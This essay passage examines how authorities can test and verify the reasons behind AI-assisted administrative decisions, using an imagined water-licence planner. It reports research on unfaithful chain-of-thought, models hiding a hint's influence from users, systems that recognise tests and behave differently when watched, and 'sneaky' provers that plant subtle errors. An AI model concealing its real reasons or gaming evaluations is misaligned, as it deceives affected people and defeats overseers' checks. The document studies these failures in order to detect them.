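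In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters refusing three requests: an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application to a master's programme. Each participant saw one style of letter throughout, either signed by an official or with a note that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave no reason, a "placebo" (a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations), the general criteria, the criteria plus a cause, or the criteria plus a counterfactual. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales.

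The table gives the estimated rise in perceived fairness, in points, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and a counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria and a cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People preferred reasons about the individual case, which is encouraging. These reasons also shrank the advantage of human decisions over automated ones from about 0.5 to about 0.2 points. But the placebo, which contained no information about the case, helped too. When a human had decided on the master's application, the placebo scored higher than the actual admission criteria.

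The style of daycare letter that did best, raising fairness scores by about 1.5 points, told the mother that she hadn't received an offer because the centres she had chosen had no places. This is much like telling the farmer that demand exceeds supply, and it still doesn't explain why other children got the places. Neither the daycare experiment nor the Dublin one included a letter in which the authority admitted that it couldn't explain part of its decision, so it is hard to predict how the farmer would react to the fuller letter, though she might well trust it less.

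Explanations could also lead officials to accept bad advice from a machine. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found no sign that they make people rely on AI advice more. In the experiment, 48 people made parole decisions with AI advice, both with and without explanations of its fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But these figures combine agreement with right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether explanations make people accept wrong answers.

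### Why an explanation rarely proves a mistake

Even an honest explanation may not help the farmer show that the authority was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines three common methods of explaining a decision. One produces counterfactuals. Another, LIME, varies the facts of a case slightly and estimates which way each fact pushes the result. The third, Anchors, looks for a set of facts that almost guarantees the same result in similar cases. People can compare the output with common sense and may notice, for instance, that asking for a bigger loan would have improved their chances of approval.

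Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the system makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case. Suppose the farmer learns that the planner would have granted the same request from the farm next door, which is almost identical to hers. If the two farms deserve the same answer, the planner must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the neighbour, and should have refused both. Since most systems make some errors, such a conflict is weak evidence against any one decision.

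Some kinds of evidence are strong enough to overturn a decision. The simplest is proof that a fact in the person's file is wrong, if correcting it changes the result. Another is relevant information that the system never considered, as when a student accused of cheating produces her earlier drafts, or a farmer shows that she has a pond where she could store water from wet days.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good systems. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a system, and different choices can produce versions that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the authority trained 100 such versions, of which 70 would refuse the farmer a licence and 30 would grant it. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong, depending on whether refusal is correct, so a version chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong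 about her. This argument works only if the facts on file are correct and the authority has no good reason to prefer the version it used. Agreement wouldn't show that the decision was correct, because all 100 versions could share the same mistake. Training 100 superintelligent planners might also be extremely expensive. Still, the farmer could use this evidence without understanding any of their forecasts.

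Huang and Grote want to let people ask for their own counterfactuals. Instead of accepting the one in her letter, the farmer could ask what the planner would have done if the river's share had been 25, or if her farm had belonged to someone else. This would make it harder for the authority to choose only convenient explanations. But she might not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also recommend caseworkers to help her. The number of possible questions grows quickly because some factors matter only in combination. With ten suspicious factors, there are 1,023 combinations to test, even if each factor has only one alternative. The authority may also have to limit her questions, since enough answers could reveal private information or let someone copy the system.

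### What a letter must never leave out

A fair letter can still leave out a great deal. Most of the schedule's 400 requirements probably had nothing to do with the farm, and she doesn't need to read about them. But the authority should always include:

- **Every figure or finding that could easily have changed the result.** For the farm, these are the forecast, the town's needs, the river's share and the size of her request. If many small factors decided a case together, the authority should say so and offer the full list.
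- **Who made each choice, and why.** The farmer shouldn't mistake the river's 30 units for a measurement. If the planner picked the number, the authority should tell her so. Olsen and colleagues note that EU law expects fuller reasons the more discretion an authority has.
- **Any part that nobody at the authority can explain.** Calling the forecast "expert analysis" would suggest that some expert could explain it.
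- **The facts on file about the applicant.** Huang and Grote point out that asking her to check them is a much better way to catch a clerical error than hoping that a counterfactual will reveal it.
- **A response to her own evidence.** If the authority can't say what is wrong with her hydrologist's forecast, it should admit that.
- **The rule it applied, and how and when she can challenge the decision.**

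The authority also needs rules for choosing between drafts. It should decide what its letters must contain before it knows who will receive them, and it should never reward a system for reducing appeals. If the system writes several versions of a letter, the authority should keep them all, and its instructions to the system, so that a court can see what the authority decided not to tell the farmer.

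## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A letter can contain everything a fair letter needs and still be wrong about why the authority refused the farm. The planner might have marked the farm down because of who owns it, then written a page about the forecast. The farmer couldn't discover this from the page, because its calculation is correct.

Finding out what produced a decision requires experiments, which cost money. Before paying for them, an authority might ask whether the law requires the reasons that actually produced the decision or only good reasons for it.

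### Whether it matters what produced the decision

Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold that administrative law calls for motivating reasons, the considerations the decision-maker actually had in mind. In their reading, American judges were looking for such reasons when they rejected the contrived explanation for the census question.

Officials sometimes give false reasons, but the law has ways to deal with this. An American court can look behind the official record after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Sarid and Ben-Zvi think this safeguard is useless against algorithms because algorithms never act in bad faith.

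Slosser and Olsen, two inventors of the administrative Turing test, argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (2025) that only the quality of the justification counts. Others can't observe an official's motives, which may have nothing to do with what makes her decision lawful. If an AI system can justify decisions as well as she can, it doesn't matter that the system has no motives. They add that the reasons belong to the institution, so an official who explains a refusal has to reconstruct the authority's reasons rather than give her own. People also tend to invent flattering explanations for what they have already done, which is partly why legal systems made decisions reviewable.

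Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar conclusion. They criticise software that explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single case. The simple model is accurate only near that case, so the next applicant gets a different explanation of the same complex model. In their view, such software is supposed to provide motivating reasons but can't. They would instead give people a right to a justification. A patient ranked low on a kidney waiting list would be entitled to a morally acceptable account of the ranking, based perhaps on need and the chance of a successful transplant. They compare this to an American appeal, in which the judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave, even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, simply favours the police.

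### A good justification with a forbidden cause

Suppose the planner refused the farm because its owner once sued the authority, but the letter gives only the sum as the reason. The sum is correct, and the authority could lawfully have refused any farm because of it. If only the quality of the justification counts, nothing is wrong with this refusal.

Few people would accept that, and Babic and colleagues don't entirely accept it either. In a footnote, they concede that an appeal judge would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe, however sound the written opinion. They also suggest that Tom's race should perhaps never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. In another of their examples, an otherwise fair and transparent algorithm for allocating organs reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who learned about the cars would trust the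 algorithm less. Bribes, race and sports cars all matter here as causes of a decision. A hospital could write Tom an excellent justification without mentioning his race, and he couldn't tell from it whether his race had counted. The right to a justification therefore needs some way of testing for forbidden causes.

Slosser and Olsen could reply that bribery, bias and discrimination are separate legal wrongs, so the duty to give reasons needn't police them. That is true, but the farmer has to suspect one of these wrongs before she can complain about it, and a respectable but false reason makes her less likely to suspect it. Their point about the institution doesn't help much either. If an official merely signs what the planner drafts, the authority's only reason for treating this farm differently is whatever led the planner to do so.

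Justifications are the weakest safeguard when more than one outcome can be justified. If 15 units were left and five farms with equally good claims each wanted all of them, the authority could justify refusing any four. A forbidden factor could then determine which farms were refused every time, even if every refusal letter gave a sound justification.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi have the stronger argument here, but nobody can fully meet their demand, because no human can state the planner's motivating reasons for a forecast of 100 units. A more modest requirement seems workable. The authority doesn't have to describe everything that happened inside the planner, but any reason it gives must have affected the decision, and nothing the law forbids may have affected it. Experiments can test both conditions, whether or not a machine is capable of bad faith. Machines are easier to test than officials, because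 testers can give a machine the same file 30 times without it remembering the earlier trials, which they can't do with an official.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If the planner did this, the authority might want to treat the text as a record of how it decided, like an official's notes.

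Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should do so without further checks. They set out four criteria for faithful reasoning:

- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should be able to change the answer. If the planner wrote that the snow was melting early, and would have forecast 100 units even after writing the opposite, the snow was irrelevant.
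- **Causal dependence.** The answer must come from the reasoning. It doesn't if the planner settled on a refusal first and then wrote an argument for it.
- **Completeness.** The reasoning must include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps should meet the normal standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

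Models can fail these criteria even on easy problems. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table of rough sums. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrongly said that it had added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

Researchers have known about such failures since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models often chose the answer in that position, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short to see whether the answers changed. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use versions of the tests. For example, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026)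 describes inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether the text that follows builds on them.

### Planting a hint

The most common test gives a model a hint and checks whether it admits to using it. It works like this:

1. The tester asks the model a question and records its answer.
2. The tester asks again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours answer B.
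3. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Another AI model reads the reasoning in those cases and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, so that the model's own mistakes don't count as the hint's influence. It also avoids multiple choice, because a model could land on one of four options by luck.

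*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

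The models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it claimed that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. So they were more open about apparent cheating than about social pressure. That would be a bad pattern in a public authority, where an improper influence is more likely to be social pressure, such as a note that the mayor dislikes the applicant.

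Young also compared the models' private reasoning with the answers they showed to the user. By a rough count of keywords, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. The model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases but never in its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though some may leave it out because the question asked only for an answer. Either way, the farmer's letter corresponds to the answer, so an authority that keeps the planner's reasoning and compares it with the letter could catch some influences that the letter leaves out.

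These scores depend heavily on the test. A different method of judging the same responses raised Young's average from 69.7% to 82.6%. He scored DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, whereas a 2025 study had given it 39%, perhaps because his hints were blunter. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are. An authority should be wary of any supplier who advertises a single faithfulness score. The bigger limitation is that a planted hint tests only the influence somebody thought to plant, so it can't reveal what drove the refusal of a real farm.

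### Editing the input

A tester can find out what drove a real decision by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the decision changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this automatically. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour. The investigator then guesses at causes and edits the prompt to test each guess, usually in 5 to 15 experiments. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

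In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code that produces random numbers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 runs the model said 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. The inputs were named "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 runs.

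The investigator also ruled out other explanations, which takes several edits because a single one can only suggest a cause. The model still made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the surrounding code, so that code wasn't the cause. Renaming only one of the inputs removed most of the errors, which suggests that the two names together misled the model. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did barely helped.

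Editing the prompt can also expose false reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so it can't have been the main reason.

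Sometimes the written reasoning leaves out the main cause without saying anything false. A user asked the same model for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 runs the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and in 27 its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote about a peace-seeker in only 3 runs. A reader who checked every sentence of the reasoning would have found no explanation for what the model did.

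Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is much less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models rarely admitted that a hint had influenced them. Training a model to explain its behaviour produced confident, specific accounts that were often wrong and that misled the strongest AI systems that read them. To test whether models have private knowledge of their own workings, the researchers trained two models to predict how edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier findings on this conflict, but the result suggests that the planner's account of its own motives deserves no special trust.

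### Restarting the reasoning at each step

An authority may also want to know which parts of the planner's written reasoning mattered. To test this in models, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, kept a model's reasoning up to a certain step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the next step included.

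If the model reaches that answer with probability V before a step and Q after it, the step's importance is Q − V. For example, if the planner would recommend refusal in 50% of runs before it writes a sentence about the soil and in 90% afterwards, the sentence's importance is 40 percentage points. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 points in either direction.

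How a reasoning step read was a poor guide to whether it affected the model's answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two nearly identical steps questioning whether it had made a mistake. One had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, while the other, in which it found a wrong sign, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of those the smallest model wrote in its ordinary mode. AI judges that read the text were bad at finding them. Du and colleagues then trained models to find them and looked at the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked as most important. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, but in correct solutions only 8% to 16% were. This is discouraging for human reviewers who hope to check a good decision by reading its reasoning, because they work from the same text.

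Hints made the model's written reasoning less likely to affect its verdict. The researchers gave a small model 100 stories about people who had clearly behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that affected the verdict. With a hint that the person had done nothing wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. It still wrote pages of reasoning, but most of it had no effect on the verdict.

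The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems, but one finding could matter a great deal for a superintelligent system. Larger models did better mainly because they were already likely to reach the right answer before writing their first step, and easy problems produced fewer steps that affected the answer than hard ones did. If this pattern continues, a planner that finds river forecasting easy might settle its forecast before it starts writing. Its written reasoning could then be clear and correct but have played no part in the decision.

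This test has limits too. A logically necessary step can still score zero, because a capable model would work it out again if the tester removed it. The test can't show whether the words of a consequential step describe what happened inside the model.

### Looking inside the system

If the written reasoning is unreliable, an authority could try to read the planner's internal activity instead, an approach called interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools: one answers questions about a model's activity, one describes the activity in words, and one breaks it into labelled features. They gave an AI agent a model's response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. The result held for two target models and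 three families of agent.

The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. Among the claims where an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activity in words included the causal link for only 0.6%. For the farm, such a tool might list the owner, the forecast and a refusal as parts of the planner's reasoning, and the authority would have to guess how they were related.

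The same tools have still helped to uncover odd behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as an AI monitor that read the full reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. A probe for one known influence may therefore work where a general search for causes doesn't. An authority could try to build one for the owner's identity, but it would first have to suspect that influence.

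Developers have also become less ambitious about understanding models completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months, such as monitoring and investigating bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic made the change partly because it worries that written reasoning will become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For now, editing the file is probably the best test available to a public authority, because it needs no access to the planner's internals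 and doesn't rely on the planner's own account.

### Testing the refusal of the farm

Suppose the planner also recommends which licences to grant and drafts the letters. Its letter to the farmer gives the low forecast as the reason. Before sending it, the authority makes copies of her file, changes one thing in each, and runs each version through the planner 30 times. The counts in this example are invented.

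| Version of the file | What should happen if the letter is right | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refusal | 30 |
| Forecast raised to 110 | Licence granted | 29 |
| Owner removed | Refusal | 4 |

With a forecast of 110, there is room for the total of 105, so the planner should grant the licence, but it still refuses in 29 runs. Removing the owner shouldn't matter, yet it almost eliminates the refusals. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because a standard estimate puts the true refusal rate between 83% and 99% with the higher forecast and between 5% and 30% without the owner.

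The authority should first check that the planner used the figure of 110, because the planner makes its own forecasts and may have ignored a number that somebody typed in. The schedules from those runs should show how much water it assumed. If it did use the figure, the authority should conclude that the letter is probably unfaithful and shouldn't send it.

The authority doesn't yet know whether the cause is forbidden, because the owner's entry may contain her name, her address, her past water use and a note about the lawsuit. It should change these one at a time to see which the refusals depend on. If they depend on a record of taking more water than her licence allowed, the planner may have had a lawful reason that the letter omitted. The authority would then have to give the farmer that reason, hear her answer and decide again, since courts such as the one in *Chenery* don't let it substitute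 a better ground later. If the refusals depend on the lawsuit or her surname, the authority should discard the recommendation and test the planner's decisions about other farms.

The forecast of 100 and the sum may still be correct, so the farmer isn't automatically entitled to water. But the authority should look closely at the 26 runs in which the planner granted a licence to a farm with no owner, even though the total was also 105. If the planner let the river drop to 25 units, it relaxed a rule for other farms that it applied strictly to her. If it found a way to save five units, perhaps by having the farm draw less on dry days, it could have done the same for her.

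### What the test would miss

Suppose the planner would refuse the farm a licence because of the water forecast alone, and also because of the lawsuit alone. If the authority removed only the lawsuit, the planner would still refuse because of the forecast, and the lawsuit would look harmless. The authority should therefore also test for forbidden causes in files where there is plenty of water, so that nothing else stands in the way of a licence.

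Deleting the owner's name achieves little if the planner can identify her from the farm's boundaries or its unusual pump. The authority would have to change these as well, and it might not know which details reveal her identity.

If a forbidden factor changes the result in only 2% of runs, a test of 30 runs is more likely than not to miss it. Across thousands of applications, many people could still lose their licences because of that factor.

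The planner may treat small farms badly because of something in its training data rather than in the file. Editing the file could reveal that small farms do worse, but not why.

The authority can test whether the forecast affected the refusal and whether editing a rainfall reading changes the forecast. It can also check that the forecast stays the same when the farm changes owners, since ownership doesn't affect the river. But a letter that gives the forecast as the reason for the refusal could pass every test without explaining why the planner forecasts 100 units rather than 105.

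### Systems that recognise tests

All these tests work only if the planner treats a copied file like a real one. Leading models already recognise many safety evaluations, and a superintelligent planner would probably be better at recognising them. Obvious giveaways include a file with no owner, since every real farm has an owner, and a forecast that doesn't match the weather.

A planner could hide its treatment of the owner by behaving differently in tests. In the edited files it would grant the licence when the forecast was 110 and refuse it when the owner was missing, as we would expect if the letter were true, but in real cases it would still penalise her. This could happen without malice, because developers who kept retraining the planner until it passed such tests might teach it to recognise the tests rather than to ignore the owner.

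A planner that recognizes a test can also look guilty when it is innocent. It might grant water to the farm with no owner only because it thought the file was an exercise and nobody would really use the water. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is hard to settle this sort of question by editing, because there is no clean way to remove a model's unspoken awareness of a test without changing anything else. Interpretability tools would be most valuable here, but they have failed on easier questions, which is a bad sign.

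The authority can make its tests harder to spot. It can replace the owner with another plausible one instead of leaving a blank, mix the edited files in with the day's real applications, and keep the test files away from whoever trains the planner. These precautions should work reasonably well on today's models but would be weaker against a planner that could look up every farm in the land register and find that one of the owners didn't exist.

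Some farms are sold every year, and the authority could compare how the planner treated each one before and after the sale. The files would be genuine, so the planner would have no test to detect. But the weather and the crops also change between applications. And if a river has only a few dozen farms, it might take years for enough sales to show a pattern, long after the farmer had lost her crop.

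## Giving reasons that can be checked without being understood

The authority can edit the farmer's file to find out whether the forecast led to the refusal, but this won't show whether the forecast is right. For some of the planner's other claims, the authority can give her checkable reasons, meaning support that she or her lawyer can test without understanding how the planner found it.

The sum in her refusal is the simplest example. The planner may have done millions of calculations before recommending a refusal, but she doesn't need to know any of them to see that 60, 30 and 15 add up to more than 100. If the four numbers are right, nobody could serve her farm. The sum takes the forecast and the river's 30 as given, so it is not evidence for either.

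Checkable reasons are justifying reasons, which support a claim without showing that the planner relied on them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between explainability and legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. An explanation describes how a model reasoned, even if it reasoned wrongly, while a legible answer lets someone verify that it is correct, however the model reached it. They think correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

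### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a pencil can check that 89 and 97 do. Computer scientists call this pair a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. The planner's schedule is also a certificate, since a clerk can check it against the 400 requirements without retracing the search.

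Refusals are harder to certify because the authority usually has to show that something can't be done. Suppose an orchard owner asks for 8 units of water. The total would be only 98, but the planner reports that no schedule has room for the orchard. Nobody could check this by trying every schedule. But the planner may be able to point to three facts among the 400 requirements. The orchard can pump only at night, its canal carries at most 20 units at night, and two older farms have a right to 15 of them. Adding the orchard's 8 would bring the total to 23, which is more than the canal can carry. It might take a supercomputer to find those three facts, but the owner can check them in a minute. He can also dispute them, perhaps by offering to buy a pump that runs during the day.

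Sometimes there is no such short conflict because the requirements clash only in combination. A proof may then have to rule out one group of schedules after another for thousands of pages. A short certificate of impossibility always exists when the requirements only limit totals and the planner can divide the water as finely as needed. But nobody knows a general way to produce one when the planner has to make many yes-or-no choices, such as which farms may pump on which nights.

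### Questioning a stronger party

When a claim has no short certificate, the weaker party can still test it by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so it asks questions the prover can't predict. The method is sound if false claims rarely pass and complete if true claims usually pass.

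A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how unpredictable questions help. Suppose an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers and hands over the resulting table. The verifier adds up a random selection of its columns, then uses the original tables to compute what the sum should be, which takes much less work than multiplying them in full. If the result contains any error, the two sums disagree at least half the time. A wrong result therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds with fresh selections. The system can't prepare for the test because it has to hand over its result before she chooses the columns.

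Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person who questions an AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. Their protocol works like this:

1. The person fixes the claim, the records it refers to and the maximum number of rounds. She also sets the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim, say 5%.
2. She picks something to check, and the system supplies the details she needs.
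3. She carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she adds to a running score of the evidence. She accepts the claim once the score is high enough, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

The checker's score starts at 1. Suppose a false claim passes a properly done check with probability at most q, and she does the check properly with probability at least c. Then a false claim passes her actual check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). She divides her score by this bound after each pass. With Freivalds' test q is 0.5, so if c is 0.98 the bound is 0.51 and each pass nearly doubles her score. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, she needs a score of at least 20 (1/0.05). Her score is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so she accepts after the fifth.

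The soundness guarantee limits her chance of accepting a false claim to the level she set, whatever the system does, even if it is dishonest. When the claim is false, each check either wipes out her score or raises it, and on average the score doesn't grow. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar in a game that doesn't favour him has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however cleverly he plays.

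Completeness depends on honesty. A true claim passes if the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. If the system succeeds in 99% of rounds and the person in 98%, a true claim survives five rounds with a probability of at least 86%. More rounds protect better against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

Several small checks can catch errors more reliably than one big one. Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test with directly multiplying two tables of 20 rows and 20 columns. Direct multiplication would catch every error if done perfectly, but it is tiring, and under their assumptions a person might accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of the test reduce that limit to 3.3%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct result is also slightly lower, at 91.1% instead of 93.8%. These figures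 depend on assumed rates of human error, and if multiplying the tables were a little less taxing, direct multiplication would also meet both of their targets.

In their simulations, one AI model defended an answer and another decided whether to accept it, with no humans involved. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with, and 101 of the 151 right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was correct. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted them in 6% of runs, and in 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. Both models are well behind today's best. The verifier challenged whatever looked weak instead of running prescribed checks, so the simulations don't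 test the guarantees.

Nobody has measured whether people can carry out such checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. The soundness guarantee also holds only if the person checks correctly often enough, even when the system words its answers to make checking difficult. For example, a planner could exploit the way clerks skim long columns of figures by putting the incriminating figure in the middle.

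### Checking the 400 requirements

The authority claims that its schedule meets all 400 requirements. A clerk could test this by checking the schedule against requirements picked at random from a list finalized before the planner began to answer.

Suppose the schedule breaks exactly one of its 400 requirements. If the clerk never checks the same requirement twice, her chance of having found the problem after n checks is n/400. She needs 380 checks to reach 95%, only 20 fewer than checking every requirement. If she picks at random each time and may repeat requirements, she needs 1,197. Zhang and colleagues find the same difficulty with a conference schedule that has 100 requirements. A person who picks requirements at random and checks correctly 90% of the time needs 332 checks to reach 95%.

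Random checks work much better if a false claim has to break many requirements at once. If any bad schedule must break at least a tenth of them, each independent random check misses the problem with a probability of at most 0.9. The probability that 29 checks all miss it is at most 0.9^29, or about 0.047, so 29 checks catch a bad schedule at least 95% of the time. This is true however long the list is, even with four million requirements.

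A random check of an ordinary schedule can easily miss an error, because the schedule may be perfect except for one August night when the river runs dry. But computer scientists can rewrite some claims so that a single error spreads almost everywhere. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the planner has to commit to a line and it is the wrong one, at least 99 of any 100 points along it are wrong, and checking one at random will almost certainly expose the error. Interactive proofs use more complicated curves for the same purpose. The rewritten claim is useless as an explanation, since it is much longer than the original and no human could read it. The method works only for claims precise enough to turn into arithmetic.

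The clerk can also make mistakes. Suppose she never misses a real breach but wrongly reports one in 1% of her checks. A perfect schedule then has a 0.99^29, or about 75%, chance of passing 29 checks, so the authority would reject about one good schedule in four. If she checked all 400, she would almost certainly reject a perfect schedule. A second clerk could reduce these errors by repeating any check that fails. The last column of the table shows how much this helps if the second clerk is equally careful and makes mistakes independently of the first.

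| What the clerk checks | Number of checks | Chance that a bad schedule passes | Chance that a perfect one passes | The same, with a second clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every requirement | 400 | 0% | 1.8% | 96% |
| Random ones without repetition, if a bad schedule breaks only one | 380 | 5% | 2.2% | 96% |
| Random ones with repetition, if a bad schedule breaks only one | 1,197 | 5% | Under 0.01% | 89% |
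| Random ones with repetition, if a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth | 29 | 4.7% | 75% | 99.7% |

The clerks' mistakes may well be related. If the layout of a page confused her, it could confuse him too.

If someone writes the requirements as code, a computer can check all 400 in less than a second, so the authority doesn't need to sample. Sampling is worthwhile when each check takes time or effort, for example because an inspector has to drive out to a sluice gate.

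The farmer, or her lawyer, may want to follow up something that looks odd instead of drawing at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random draw, but the score then grows only as fast as the random draws justify. In their conference example, a person who drew at random in one round out of five would need 1,663 passes instead of 332. Following up oddities could therefore expose a bad schedule quickly but would do little to confirm a good one.

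### Training a system to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024 with grade-school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, got worse at telling which were right.

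The researchers then set up a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest tricks. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became easier for the contractors to judge. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler and harder for the contractors to spot, although that part of the study had design flaws.

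The training made the prover less accurate than a model trained only to be right, a loss that the researchers call the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. A water authority would be reluctant to accept that loss of accuracy, since a planner that got many more forecasts wrong would refuse more farms by mistake.

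Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by training two models. They train the solver only to get the right answer, and the translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model they trained with a method similar to the older one was right 22.3% of the time. These were small, dated models, and no humans tested whether the translations were easier to check. The researchers themselves observed only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

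The paper calls a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the original. This is a much weaker standard than the one for faithful reasons, which must match what actually produced the decision. If the owner's old lawsuit had caused a refusal, a translator could justify the refusal with the sum instead, and that justification would pass every check.

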